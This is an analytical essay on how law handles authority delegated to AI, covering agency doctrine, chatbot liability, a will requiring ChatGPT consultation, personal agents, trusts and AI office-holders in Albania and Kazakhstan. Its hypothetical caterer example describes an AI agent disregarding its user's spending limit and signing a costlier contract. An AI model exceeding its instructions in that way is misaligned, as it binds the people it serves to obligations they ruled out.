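# Legal authority delegated to AI systems: the cases, the case for restricting it, and the replies

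## What it means to give a machine authority

Delegating legal authority to AI systems means letting software make decisions that the law used to leave to humans. A mother in Abu Dhabi is preparing a will that would require her son's guardians to consult ChatGPT before major decisions about his upbringing, though the guardians would still make every decision themselves, as Khaleej Times reported in *UAE mother writes ChatGPT into will to guide son's upbringing* (2026). A draft law in the US state of Delaware would go further and let an AI agent manage a company that would not need any directors or employees, according to the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through accounts and tools.

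### Authority, agents and persons

Legal authority is the power to change someone's rights or duties by a decision that the law recognises. A director's vote can help commit a company to a merger, and an official's signature can end a family's benefit. A satnav has no legal authority because, although it may change where a driver goes, it doesn't change anyone's rights. Delegating legal authority means passing a legally recognised decision, or the power to make it, to someone or something else.

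*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) takes its definition of agency from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law. Agency arises when one person, the agent, agrees with another, the principal, to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent can then bind the principal, for example by signing a contract. Since no principal can spell out every detail, the agent's authority also covers what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want. Desai and Riedl imagine a manager who tells an assistant at three in the afternoon to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and who then picks up the phone. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when the post would have cost $75. Whether the assistant had authority to spend the extra money depends on whether the assistant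 reasonably believed the manager would want that.

Engineers use "agent" for software that acts with some independence. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, and the Restatement's definition requires both to consent. A program may look like a legal agent to the other party in a transaction, but it cannot consent, and it has no job or reputation to lose if it misbehaves. Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, would therefore not apply agency law directly to AI agents. They treat it as a list of harms for engineers to design against, and they observe that engineers have so far omitted disloyalty and conflicts of interest from their own list.

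A legal person is a human, company or other body that can hold rights and duties in its own name. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes natural persons, whom the law recognises because of what they are, from fictional persons such as companies, which exist only because the law creates them. Most legal systems treat everything else as an object. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day have the status of "electronic persons", but the paper reports that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter.

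Cases in which the law seems to treat objects as persons are still about the rights and duties of humans. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the wine was nominally the defendant, but this only let a court determine who should have the casks. Where a river has legal personality, the legal person is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. Alexander and colleagues do expect it to become harder to classify AI systems as objects. They think today's disputes over copyright and liability may be manageable, and worry more about what courts will do when people try to marry companion robots or leave them an inheritance.

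### Five steps and two questions

There is a lot of room between asking a machine for its opinion and giving it a power of its own. Five steps divide it up:

1. Optional advice: a human may consult the system and may ignore it.
2. Advice that must be sought: a document or rule obliges the human to consult the system, and the human still decides.
3. A decision that a human signs: the system prepares the decision, which has no effect until a human approves it.
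4. A decision that takes effect without a signature: the system's output changes someone's rights at once, even if a human can correct it later.
5. A power held by the system in its own name: the system itself is the holder of the office or the right.

The Abu Dhabi will is on the second step. The Delaware draft reaches the fourth and has some features of the fifth, since an AI agent would manage the company while the company owned the property and made the contracts. No AI system is fully on the fifth step today, because only a legal person can hold rights and duties in its own name.

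An AI system's authority on paper may differ from its authority in practice, so each case requires asking what power the document grants and who actually decides. Delegation is formal when it is written into a law, contract, will, charter or appointment. It is de facto when a human still signs but no longer decides. An official who approves three hundred machine-drafted refusals in a morning is very probably no longer making the decisions, even though no statute or contract has changed. Conversely, a charter may name an AI system as the decision-maker while the staff who operate it choose what to ask it and which answers to use.

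### Attribution

Even if an AI system is not a person, its acts have many legal effects through attribution, the legal rule that treats an act as the act of a particular person or company. Companies could not act without this rule, since a company has no body or mind of its own.

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the rule works because the law has never depended on knowing anyone's private thoughts. Their main example from contract law is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a Virginia court held a man to the sale of his farm although he insisted that he had signed as a joke. The court relied on the meaning that his words and conduct reasonably conveyed to the buyer. American legislation on electronic commerce even allows "electronic agents" to make contracts when no human is watching. Gervais and Nay argue that the intention a contract needs then comes from the earlier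 human decision to use the system.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tested the idea on a chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot on the site wrongly answered that passengers who had already travelled could still get the reduced bereavement fare by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer included a link to a page on which the airline ruled out claims made after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the refund well within the 90 days. Over months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not settle.

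Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the argument to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. He also held that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement that causes loss to someone who reasonably relies on it) and ordered it to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

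This ruling's importance is easy to overstate. Rivers decided a small claim on written submissions, against an airline that had not filed the contract terms it wanted to rely on, and the decision does not bind courts in the United States, where lawyers often cite it. The chatbot only gave advice, and the airline kept the power to grant or refuse the refund. Still, the airline tried to avoid liability to a customer by shifting responsibility to its own software, and Rivers rejected that attempt completely.

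California adopted a similar rule in October 2025. Under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Jones Walker notes on Mondaq that the statute is narrow, because defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and shared fault, and the involvement of AI does not by itself make anyone liable.

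Rivers could treat the chatbot as one more web page because it did little that a web page could not do. An AI agent that improvises is harder to treat that way. Gervais and Nay ran fifty trials in which an AI agent had to build a working server while they introduced a series of failures, such as missing components and corrupted settings. The agent never drifted from its goal, and under the tightest constraints agents switched programming languages, though nothing in their instructions suggested it. No human chose those steps, but Gervais and Nay argue that agency law already binds principals to acts they neither foresaw nor wanted, so a gap between the instruction and the act is no reason to release the principal.

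### Status, attribution and governance

The "phantom agent" in the title of Gervais and Nay's paper is one that affects people's legal rights but can't be found when someone must be held responsible. The paper separates three matters that arguments about AI personhood often conflate. Status concerns whether an entity is a legal person with rights of its own. Attribution concerns whose act, and whose intention, the law considers some conduct to be. Governance covers ways of managing risk and compensating harm, such as regulation, liability rules and insurance. A court can attribute a chatbot's statement to an airline, and a legislature can require the airline to insure against such statements, without either deciding whether the chatbot is a person.

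One objection is that attribution amounts to personhood, because a court that treats a system's conduct as intentional has in effect made the system an actor. Gervais and Nay reply that attribution applies one legal doctrine at a time, whereas personhood would bring many legal consequences at once. Behaviour that makes a product defective in a negligence suit, for example, does not by itself prove criminal intent. Attribution also gives the system no right to own property or to sue. Their main point is that responsibility always rests with a human or a company, since the AI is "the means of attribution, not its target."

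Nay is an interested party. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) discloses that Nay is the chief executive of the AI company Norm Ai and that the article is a joint announcement of the Delaware plan with the state's secretary of state. The separation of the three matters is still sound, and it clears up much confused argument. It establishes that a legal route exists from the machine to a responsible person, but it doesn't show that an injured person can follow that route to the end.

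Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that there is often a "legal attribution gap" when AI agents act. Existing technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a given account, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority under which it acted. When agents from several organisations deal with one another, courts would have to establish these facts slowly and after the event. Blycha and colleagues promote a system that ties each registered agent to an identified legal person, which gives them a reason to see the gap as large.

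The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since both hold that a person or company should be responsible for what the software does. They differ over whether existing law is enough to identify the right one. Identifying the responsible party was easy in *Moffatt*, which involved one airline, one website and a screenshot of the chatbot's answer.

A court may attribute a decision to a company even though no human there made it. That gives the injured party someone to sue, which may be enough when the dispute is over a wrong airfare. But even successful attribution is not enough where the law gave a power to a particular person in order to get that person's judgment.

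### The rule against delegating further

Under an old legal maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, a delegate may not delegate further. Willis's 1943 article of that name traces the maxim to the law of principal and agent and describes it as basic to administrative law, where it limits the discretion that statutes give to officials. The reasoning is that whoever chose the delegate presumably did so for that person's qualities, and a handover defeats the choice. In the eighteenth-century English case *Alexander v. Alexander*, the judge held that someone entrusted with a personal power to allot money could not leave the allotment to somebody else's discretion. But a delegate could generally leave to others acts that called for no judgment, which suggests that software may add up a claimant's income more freely than it may decide whether the claimant has suffered hardship.

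The maxim restricts some people much more than others. People selling their own cars hold that power in their own right, and nobody selected them for their judgment. They may let a program set the price, and they will be bound by the result because it is attributed to them. Officials have less freedom to delegate. In Australia, a person in whom Parliament vests a power must exercise it personally unless statute or common law allows otherwise (Sibley 2024, *Public Law Essentials*). Arbitrators, the private judges whom the parties to a dispute appoint, get their power from the parties' agreement, and parties who chose a retired judge for her experience have not agreed to let her software decide. The maxim also applies in parts of private life, since trustees and guardians hold their powers for someone else's benefit.

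Willis calls the maxim "at most a rule of construction", meaning a presumption about how to read the statute or agreement that conferred the power. Clear words can override that presumption, so a legislature that wants a computer to decide can generally provide for it.

Courts have also relaxed the rule against delegation for practical reasons. Molot (1994), in *The Carltona Doctrine and the Recent Amendments to the Interpretation Act*, discusses the best-known exception, from the English case *Carltona Ltd v. Commissioners of Works* (1943). It lets officials exercise powers that a statute gives to their minister, because no minister could personally take every decision a department makes. The same argument could be made for software. But the officials in *Carltona* were civil servants who could exercise judgment, and their minister answered to Parliament for them, so it is far from obvious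 that the exception covers a program.

The maxim applies to an official who openly hands a decision over, but it is hard to enforce against one who signs the software's draft unread. On paper, that official has delegated nothing, so a challenger would have to prove that the draft went unread. This weakness matters more for AI than it did for clerks and deputies.

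## Private decisions: wills, trusts and personal AI agents

The Abu Dhabi mother's draft will would require guardians to write down how they reached each decision, which partly addresses the problem of the human who signs without reading. Byron James of the law firm Expatriate Law drafted the seven-page document, which calls its AI provisions the "Living Wishes Protocol".

Khaleej Times, which reviewed the draft, reported that guardians would have to consult ChatGPT before they changed the boy's school, moved him to another city or country, or arranged non-urgent medical or psychological treatment. They would also have to consult it on major decisions about his religious upbringing and his contact with his mother's family. Each time, they would give the system the relevant facts and a "Living Wishes Record", in which the mother sets out her values and her hopes for her son. They would keep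 a confidential record of their questions, the answers and their decisions, which the executors, a court or an independent adviser could ask to see. Spear's, which saw a redacted copy, quotes the clause that requires this record to include "any reason for departing from the output", but guardians would not have to give a reason for following it.

On paper, ChatGPT has no appointment under the will and no authority over the child, and nobody may present its answers as the mother's voice or as what she would have decided. Guardians must also weigh the boy's wishes, which count for more as he grows up, and their own view of his welfare. Once a year until he turns 18, they would review his education, health and friendships and ask whether the mother's record still suited him. A separate human adviser would check at least once a year whether the AI system was still suitable. Ignoring the protocol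 would not automatically end a guardian's appointment or void the decision.

None of this was in force when Khaleej Times published its report on 12 October 2026. The will was still unregistered, and no court had approved it. James said that the wording could change and that parts of it might move to a separate letter of wishes. He had not yet decided how guardians would store the mother's record, or how they would avoid uploading a child's intimate history to a commercial AI service.

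### The cost of disagreeing

The clause about reasons makes it easier for a guardian to accept ChatGPT's suggestion than to reject it. Only a guardian who rejects it must write down reasons, which a judge may later read, perhaps because a grandmother thinks she sees too little of the boy. If the decision turns out badly, a guardian who accepted the suggestion can point to the mother's own procedure, while one who rejected it has left a record that a system primed with her values recommended something else. A tired or cautious guardian therefore has a good reason to go along with the output.

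It is also unclear who would gain the power that the guardian lost. The mother would gain some of it, on the questions her record covers. But she cannot foresee every treatment or school that might come up over fifteen years, and on the questions her record doesn't cover, the model's answer will depend largely on how OpenAI trained it.

Several things should weaken the effect. Guardians choose the facts and phrase the question, so they can often steer the answer. The draft sets no automatic penalty for ignoring that answer, and having to write reasons for doing so may make a guardian think harder, as the mother presumably wants. No guardian has worked under the clause, so any estimate is partly guesswork, but ChatGPT would most likely change some close decisions and make little difference where a guardian had a firm view. Requiring reasons for every decision, whether or not it matched the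 output, would keep the record and remove most of the pressure to agree.

### Ceding judgment without a document

People also hand personal decisions to AI systems when no will or contract requires it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer chatbot, and Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product.

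To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales. "Reality distortion potential" covers conversations that could leave the user with false beliefs. "Value judgment distortion potential" covers users handing moral judgments to the AI. "Action distortion potential", the scale closest to delegation, covers users handing over decisions or actions that depend on their own values.

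Severe cases were rare. The most common was reality distortion, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports severe action distortion potential in about one in 6,000. Rates were much higher in some subjects when moderate cases were included. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and wellness, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

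In the more serious cases of action distortion, users asked what to say to a partner or an employer, accepted Claude's script word for word and came back for the next instruction. In a group of about fifty cases, people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many then expressed regret, writing things like "it wasn't me". Signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of all conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider that figure a lower bound, because people who regret following advice don't always tell the chatbot.

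In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also rated these conversations favorably more often than average. The researchers could not establish why the rate rose, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

The study covers only one company's chatbot and examines each conversation in isolation, so it mostly measures the potential for harm and seldom shows what the user did next. The stronger model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose test on a four-level scale, since grading a "mild" case as "moderate" counts as a success.

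The guardians in the Abu Dhabi will would be asking about health, upbringing and family, which are close to the subjects where the study found the highest rates. A guardian who always took ChatGPT's answer would resemble the study's severe category, in which a user outsources many decisions across different parts of life. The study's percentages do not apply to the guardians, because Claude's users chose to ask and the guardians would have to. Sharma and colleagues compare deference with a patient's reliance on a doctor, which does no harm if the doctor serves the patient's interests as the patient sees them. But the study does show people giving up their judgment without a legal document pushing them to, so a clause that denies the software any authority does little to prevent a guardian from leaving the decisions to it.

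### How a personal AI agent binds its user

Personal AI agents can themselves take actions that change people's rights, whereas a chatbot's advice has that effect only if a human acts on it. Meta launched an agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI announced Dots three weeks later, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* (2026). Both run on their own cloud computers, connect to the user's accounts and keep working after the user closes the app.

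Meta built Muse for everyday people and small businesses, and offers a free tier in the United States and Canada. Dots at first required a plan costing at least $100 a month, but OpenAI opened them to a lower subscription tier on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

How much authority users delegate to these AI agents depends on a setting. Meta says Muse asks permission before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and OpenAI lets users decide which actions a Dot needs their approval for. A human makes the final decision on a purchase that waits for approval, but once the user turns the prompt off, the agent's purchases take effect without it. The default setting therefore matters a great deal, and Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* found that Muse's default prompted the user for only some actions.

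Agency law uses two doctrines to decide when a principal must honour a deal that someone else made. Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, as in the courier example. Under apparent authority, a deal binds the principal if the principal's own words or conduct lead the other party reasonably to believe that the agent may make it, even if the agent had private orders not to.

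Neither doctrine applies directly to software, which cannot consent to act for anyone. American states addressed much of this problem through the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, and the federal E-SIGN Act applies alongside it. The uniform act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a human reviewing each step. Under *Section 14*, as enacted in Massachusetts, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

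The commissioners reasoned that an electronic agent is a tool, and that people who use tools are generally responsible for the results because a tool has no will of its own. They gave simple examples, such as an online bookseller's ordering system and a carmaker's computer that orders parts as programmed. But they foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

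### An order for $8,000

Suppose a caterer, Maria Costa, tells her AI agent to buy a used oven for no more than $5,000. The agent emails a dealer from her account, agrees to a price of $8,000 and signs the dealer's electronic order form. The dealer does not know about the limit.

If Costa had sent a human assistant, the assistant would have had no actual authority to pay $8,000, because Costa had ruled it out. Costa would still owe the dealer the full price if she had, for example, introduced the assistant as the person who buys all her equipment, because that would have created apparent authority. She could then recover her loss from the assistant, who disobeyed her. If she had done nothing to suggest that the assistant had authority, she would owe the dealer nothing, but the dealer could claim against the assistant.

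With the AI agent, Costa is very probably bound to pay the $8,000. On the commissioners' view, the program was her tool, and her limit was an instruction to it that the dealer could not see. A court that reasoned by analogy with agency law would probably reach the same result, because Costa connected the software to her email account and let it write in her name. But the Act alone does not settle the matter, because it largely leaves to other law the questions of whose act an electronic record is and what effect a mistake has.

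The answer would change if the dealer knew about the limit, for example because the AI agent's first email had mentioned that Costa could spend at most $5,000. The dealer could then hardly claim to have reasonably believed that she had agreed to $8,000, and contract law is reluctant to let one party profit from a mistake it knew the other was making. The answer would also change if the software had asked Costa to approve the purchase and she had tapped "yes" without looking at the price. She would then have made the contract herself, so the dealer would not need to rely on any theory about AI agents.

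The case for binding the user is stronger with software than with a human assistant, because a dealer who cannot hold Costa to the order has no claim against a program. Costa might recover the extra $3,000 from a disobedient assistant, but with an AI agent she would have to pursue the company that supplied it. Qazinform's *OpenAI unveils Dots as Meta's Muse reshapes AI assistant race* (2026) reported that Meta and OpenAI both warn that their AI agents can make mistakes, and that OpenAI also advises users to review consequential work.

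Technical limits can prevent some of these disputes. Desai and Riedl expect much of the protection to come from APIs, the interfaces programs use to make requests of one another, because a service can refuse requests its rules don't allow. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site altogether. In Costa's case, a payment card capped at $5,000 would have stopped the payment, but the AI agent could still have signed the order form, so she could still have owed the money.

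Companies may find it harder than Costa to deny that they authorised a deal. OpenAI is testing specialist Dots with their own identities and credentials in areas such as procurement and commercial contracting. A company that gives an AI agent a company email address and puts it in charge of purchasing has in effect told its suppliers that they can rely on what the agent agrees to.

### Why trusts are harder

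Costa risked her own money, but a trustee holds property for someone else, the beneficiary. The trustee is a fiduciary, someone bound by law to act loyally and carefully for another. Binding the trustee to a bad purchase does little to help a beneficiary whose inheritance paid for it. Under trust law, the question is therefore whether the trustee should have handed over the decision at all.

American trustees once generally could not delegate the choice of investments. Palkowski's *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* traces this rule through the Restatement (Second) of Trusts of 1957, which barred trustees from delegating acts that they could reasonably be required to perform themselves. Courts also judged each investment separately, following an 1830 Massachusetts decision, *Harvard College v. Amory*, that required trustees to invest as prudent men manage their own affairs.

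By the late twentieth century this approach looked out of date. Economists had shown that a portfolio's risk depends on how the values of its assets move together, and inflation was reducing the real value of trusts that had kept to safe assets. Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law of 1994, courts judge the portfolio as a whole, and trustees may delegate investment and management. Trustees must use reasonable care, skill and caution in choosing the agent, setting the terms of the delegation and periodically reviewing the agent's work. A trustee who meets these conditions is not responsible for the agent's investment decisions, as a Pennsylvania court held in *In re Estate of Cooper* (2005). Forty-four states and the District of Columbia had adopted versions of the Act by 2008.

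Palkowski argues that software can probably be a permitted delegate. The Act does not define "agent", and courts applying it look at how carefully the trustee chose and supervised the delegate and pay little attention to what kind of delegate it was. Palkowski found no statute that categorically excludes AI systems. On this view a trustee would have to study a system's record, data and conflicts of interest, specify which assets it may trade and how much risk it may take, and check it again after every significant update. The trustee would find it harder to prove careful selection if nobody could inspect the system's reasoning.

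This is good advice for a trustee who uses software, but the legal conclusion is doubtful. The Act releases a careful trustee from responsibility for the agent's decisions, but it also makes the agent owe a duty of reasonable care in the delegated work. The second rule compensates for the first, because beneficiaries who lose a claim against the trustee gain one against the agent. Software can't owe a duty or pay damages, so if it counted as the agent, beneficiaries would lose their claim against a careful trustee without gaining another. Palkowski seems to recognize the difficulty, and ends by describing AI as a tool for which the trustee remains responsible.

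It makes more sense to distinguish software from delegates. A trustee who personally runs an investment program has delegated nothing in law and answers for the results, whereas one who hires an investment firm to run the same program has delegated to the firm, which can owe duties and be sued. The Trustee Act 2000, which applies in England and Wales, supports this distinction. Brown (2024), in *Artificial intelligence & Trusts and Trustees*, notes that the Act lets trustees authorise "any person" to carry out functions that they may delegate, and a program is not a person. Brown does not oppose trustees using AI, but wants official guidance and some reform of the Act.

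The American Act also covers only investment and management. Many trustees can decide who gets money and when, such as whether to pay for one child's medical treatment from a fund all the children share. The usual advice, which Palkowski repeats, is that trustees should not delegate such decisions, even to a human professional. The person who set up the trust chose the trustee to make those judgments, which is also the reason behind the older maxim that delegates may not delegate.

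### AI agents that resemble trustees

In *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Winston Ma, who teaches at NYU School of Law, asks which legal role OpenClaw resembles. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that spread rapidly in early 2026. A user might tell it to manage an inbox for a week or negotiate a contract with a supplier. It then starts up on a timer, checks its goals and acts, often while the user is asleep.

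Ma argues that this goes beyond ordinary agency and has features of trusteeship. A trustee has continuous authority, and so must use judgment and act without waiting for instructions. A trustee also owes loyalty to a beneficiary and answers to people who may never have agreed to the arrangement. Ma sees trustee-like attributes in OpenClaw on all of these points, but notes that it is not a legal person, nobody can sue it, and it holds no legal title to property. Its only "fiduciary duty" is its system prompt, the standing instructions someone has written for it, and no court can enforce those against it.

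Like a trustee, OpenClaw has continuous authority and exercises judgment, but so does a hired manager. The resemblance is weak on loyalty and accountability, which are what make someone a trustee. Most OpenClaw users also own the accounts it manages and can switch it off, whereas beneficiaries generally cannot give their trustee orders. The resemblance becomes more worrying when a real trustee connects such software to a trust's accounts, because the beneficiaries may not know about it.

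Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, would address the missing loyalty by placing fiduciary duties on the company that offers the AI system to the public. Whether the company owed these duties would depend on how it marketed and designed the system, how the system presented itself in conversation and how users actually relied on it. The company would then have to avoid self-dealing, show competence that matched what it had built the system to do, and keep confidences. For instance, it could not take secret payments from sellers for steering shoppers towards their goods. Nor could it use its standard terms of service to escape these duties.

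Marks thinks courts could apply these duties without new legislation, because they have long recognised new kinds of fiduciary relationship on the facts of particular cases. A similar proposal from more than a decade ago, to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries", never took hold in law. Marks believes AI systems are a better fit than platforms, since companies sell them as advisers, therapists and agents, and users delegate real decisions to them. The duties would be hardest to apply to software like OpenClaw, which people can download and set up themselves, because a court would first have to decide which company, if any, had invited the user's trust.

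## Public titles: Albania's AI minister and Kazakhstan's AI board member

Ministers and company directors hold powers in their own names, so a program that held either office would be on the fifth of the five steps. In September 2025, Albania gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister, and Kazakhstan put a system called SKAI on the board of its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna.

### From chatbot to minister

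Diella, whose name means "sun", started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online platform, where it helped people obtain officially sealed documents. According to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it.

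Prime Minister Edi Rama presented his new cabinet to a Socialist Party assembly on 11 September 2025, with Diella as the member responsible for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported him as saying that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions in which firms bid for public contracts. According to Particle.news' *Albania Appoints AI 'Minister' Diella to Run Public Tenders*, the decisions were to move from the ministries to Diella in stages. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) quotes Rama's promise of "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption". The government did not explain how humans would supervise the system or what would stop someone from manipulating it.

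The legal basis was much more modest. A presidential decree authorised Rama to create a virtual ministry based on AI, according to Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025). The decree empowered Rama, who then gave the software its title. Parliament approved the cabinet on 18 September, in a session that included a recorded video of Diella's avatar saying it had no personal ambitions or interests. Diella has no building, staff or budget, and El País reported a year later that the government had never named a person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions.

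That omission is central to the constitutional objection. Opposition politicians, including Gazmend Bardhi, called the appointment potentially unconstitutional, and the Democratic Party has since asked the Constitutional Court who must answer for any decision Diella makes. Parliament can question a human minister, and prosecutors can charge one. If Diella wrongly rejected a bid, a court could attribute the decision to the Albanian state, but no minister would have to explain it or resign over it. The government could reply that Rama answers for whatever he sets up under the decree, which would mean that he holds the procurement portfolio himself and uses Diella as a tool.

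### The case against human officials

Supporters of the idea have a serious argument that software could reduce corruption in procurement. Albania is a candidate to join the European Union, and the European Commission's annual reports on the country regularly raise corruption, especially in procurement. Unlike an official, software that scores bids can't be bribed or threatened and has no relatives to favour. It could apply the published criteria consistently, flag a specification that only one firm can meet, and keep a full log for auditors.

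Albania also has some experience of automation removing bribes. In 24 Orë's *Rama*, the prime minister recalls that people once had to queue and pay a bribe for a birth certificate, which they can now get online for free. He says 95% of public services are available online. Automating a service removes the official who could demand a bribe, and this benefit did not require making the software a minister.

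The same benefit is harder to get in tenders. The correct contents of a birth certificate are already in a register, but in a tender somebody must decide what to buy, how to describe it and how to weigh price against quality. A firm that influences those choices can win even if the scoring is honest. Bribes might then go to the people who write the specifications or configure the software. Rama's current plan deals with part of this problem, since Diella would also oversee the specifications and the calculation of price ceilings.

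Statistics also support Rama. In a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said that 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 were direct negotiations without competition, compared with 2.4% last year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, against 32.3% in the European Union. But Albania achieved these results before Diella had any part in tenders, so the credit belongs to ordinary legal reform and human administrators. The figures also measure only formal competition, and a rigged tender can have several bidders.

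### Has Diella decided a tender?

Prosecutors suspect that kind of rigging at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. In December 2025 they announced that they had placed its director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest. They accuse the two of working with criminal intermediaries to control tenders through intimidation, according to Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025). The contracts were worth tens of millions of euros, and the authorities have frozen more than €40 million in property, vehicles and cash. In a New York Times report that Koha reprinted, Rama responded that "we have to wait and see".

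These are accusations, and El País found no indication that anyone had used Diella's own platform for wrongdoing. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money, which goes further than that evidence. Still, the case weakens the claim that software cannot be corrupted, because whoever runs a system can usually change what it does. AKSHI is also under the prime minister's authority, so a minister that was supposed to be free of political interests depends on people who answer to him.

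Diella has almost certainly not decided any tender. In September 2026 the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear nearly a year after the appointment. Reida Kashta, head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the network that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker.

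The official timetable fits this account. In March 2026 Rama said the reform, which matters for Albania's membership talks with the European Union, had to be complete in 2027, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that in September the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set autumn 2027 as the target for first bringing AI into procurement. She spoke at the signing of an agreement under which UNOPS, a United Nations agency, will give the state's central purchasing body six months of technical support.

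On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement and said the government was ready to start building the electronic system for it. The software would assemble a file on each firm from more than 40 public registers, so businesses would no longer have to collect certificates before bidding. It would also analyse risks, help draft the tender documents and oversee the evaluation of bids. The Media and Information Agency, a government body, said that under the plan technology would support every stage and people would still make the decisions.

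At the same event, Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which will join Diella and focus on particular procurement processes. He also said that anyone with concerns could check the process manually, page by page. According to Albeu, he conceded that this was "contrary to what was said at the beginning" and promised that the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen".

This plan gives Diella far less authority than awarding every tender would, and it is a better plan. A system that prepares an award for a human to approve is on the third step. Manual checking will protect losing bidders only if the checker can also change the result, which Rama did not promise. He still describes procurement carried out entirely by AI as his dream.

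### SKAI's seat on the board

Samruk-Kazyna's group includes the oil company KazMunayGas and other large state businesses. The Kazakh government is the fund's only shareholder and chooses its board, which Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov chairs. SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined the board on 26 September 2025. The following week, the fund presented it to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev as the region's first "digital independent member of the Board of Directors with voting rights" (Samruk-Kazyna, *First in the Region*, 2025).

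SKAI is built on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. It analyses the fund's internal rules, outside regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) states that the fund uploaded all board documents from 2008 onward and that SKAI "was trained accordingly". Uploading documents is different from training on them, because a system can look up stored documents without its model learning from them. Either way, a system that relies so heavily on the board's past decisions will probably tend to agree with the board.

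At its first meeting, in October 2025, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in nine months, to 721 billion tenge. A staff member could have given the same briefing. The published comparison lists 414 contracts with 516 producers for the previous year, which can hardly be right, though the error may have come from the press office rather than the software.

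Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, gave the best evidence on SKAI's votes at a government briefing in January 2026. The board considers three to seven questions at each meeting, and SKAI produces an opinion on each one and votes accordingly. It had voted "for" on practically all of them, "like the other members", according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). The fund's annual report, in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, records that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after it joined, but does not list individual votes. Sixteen of the board's 21 meetings that year were absentee votes, in which members vote without gathering for discussion.

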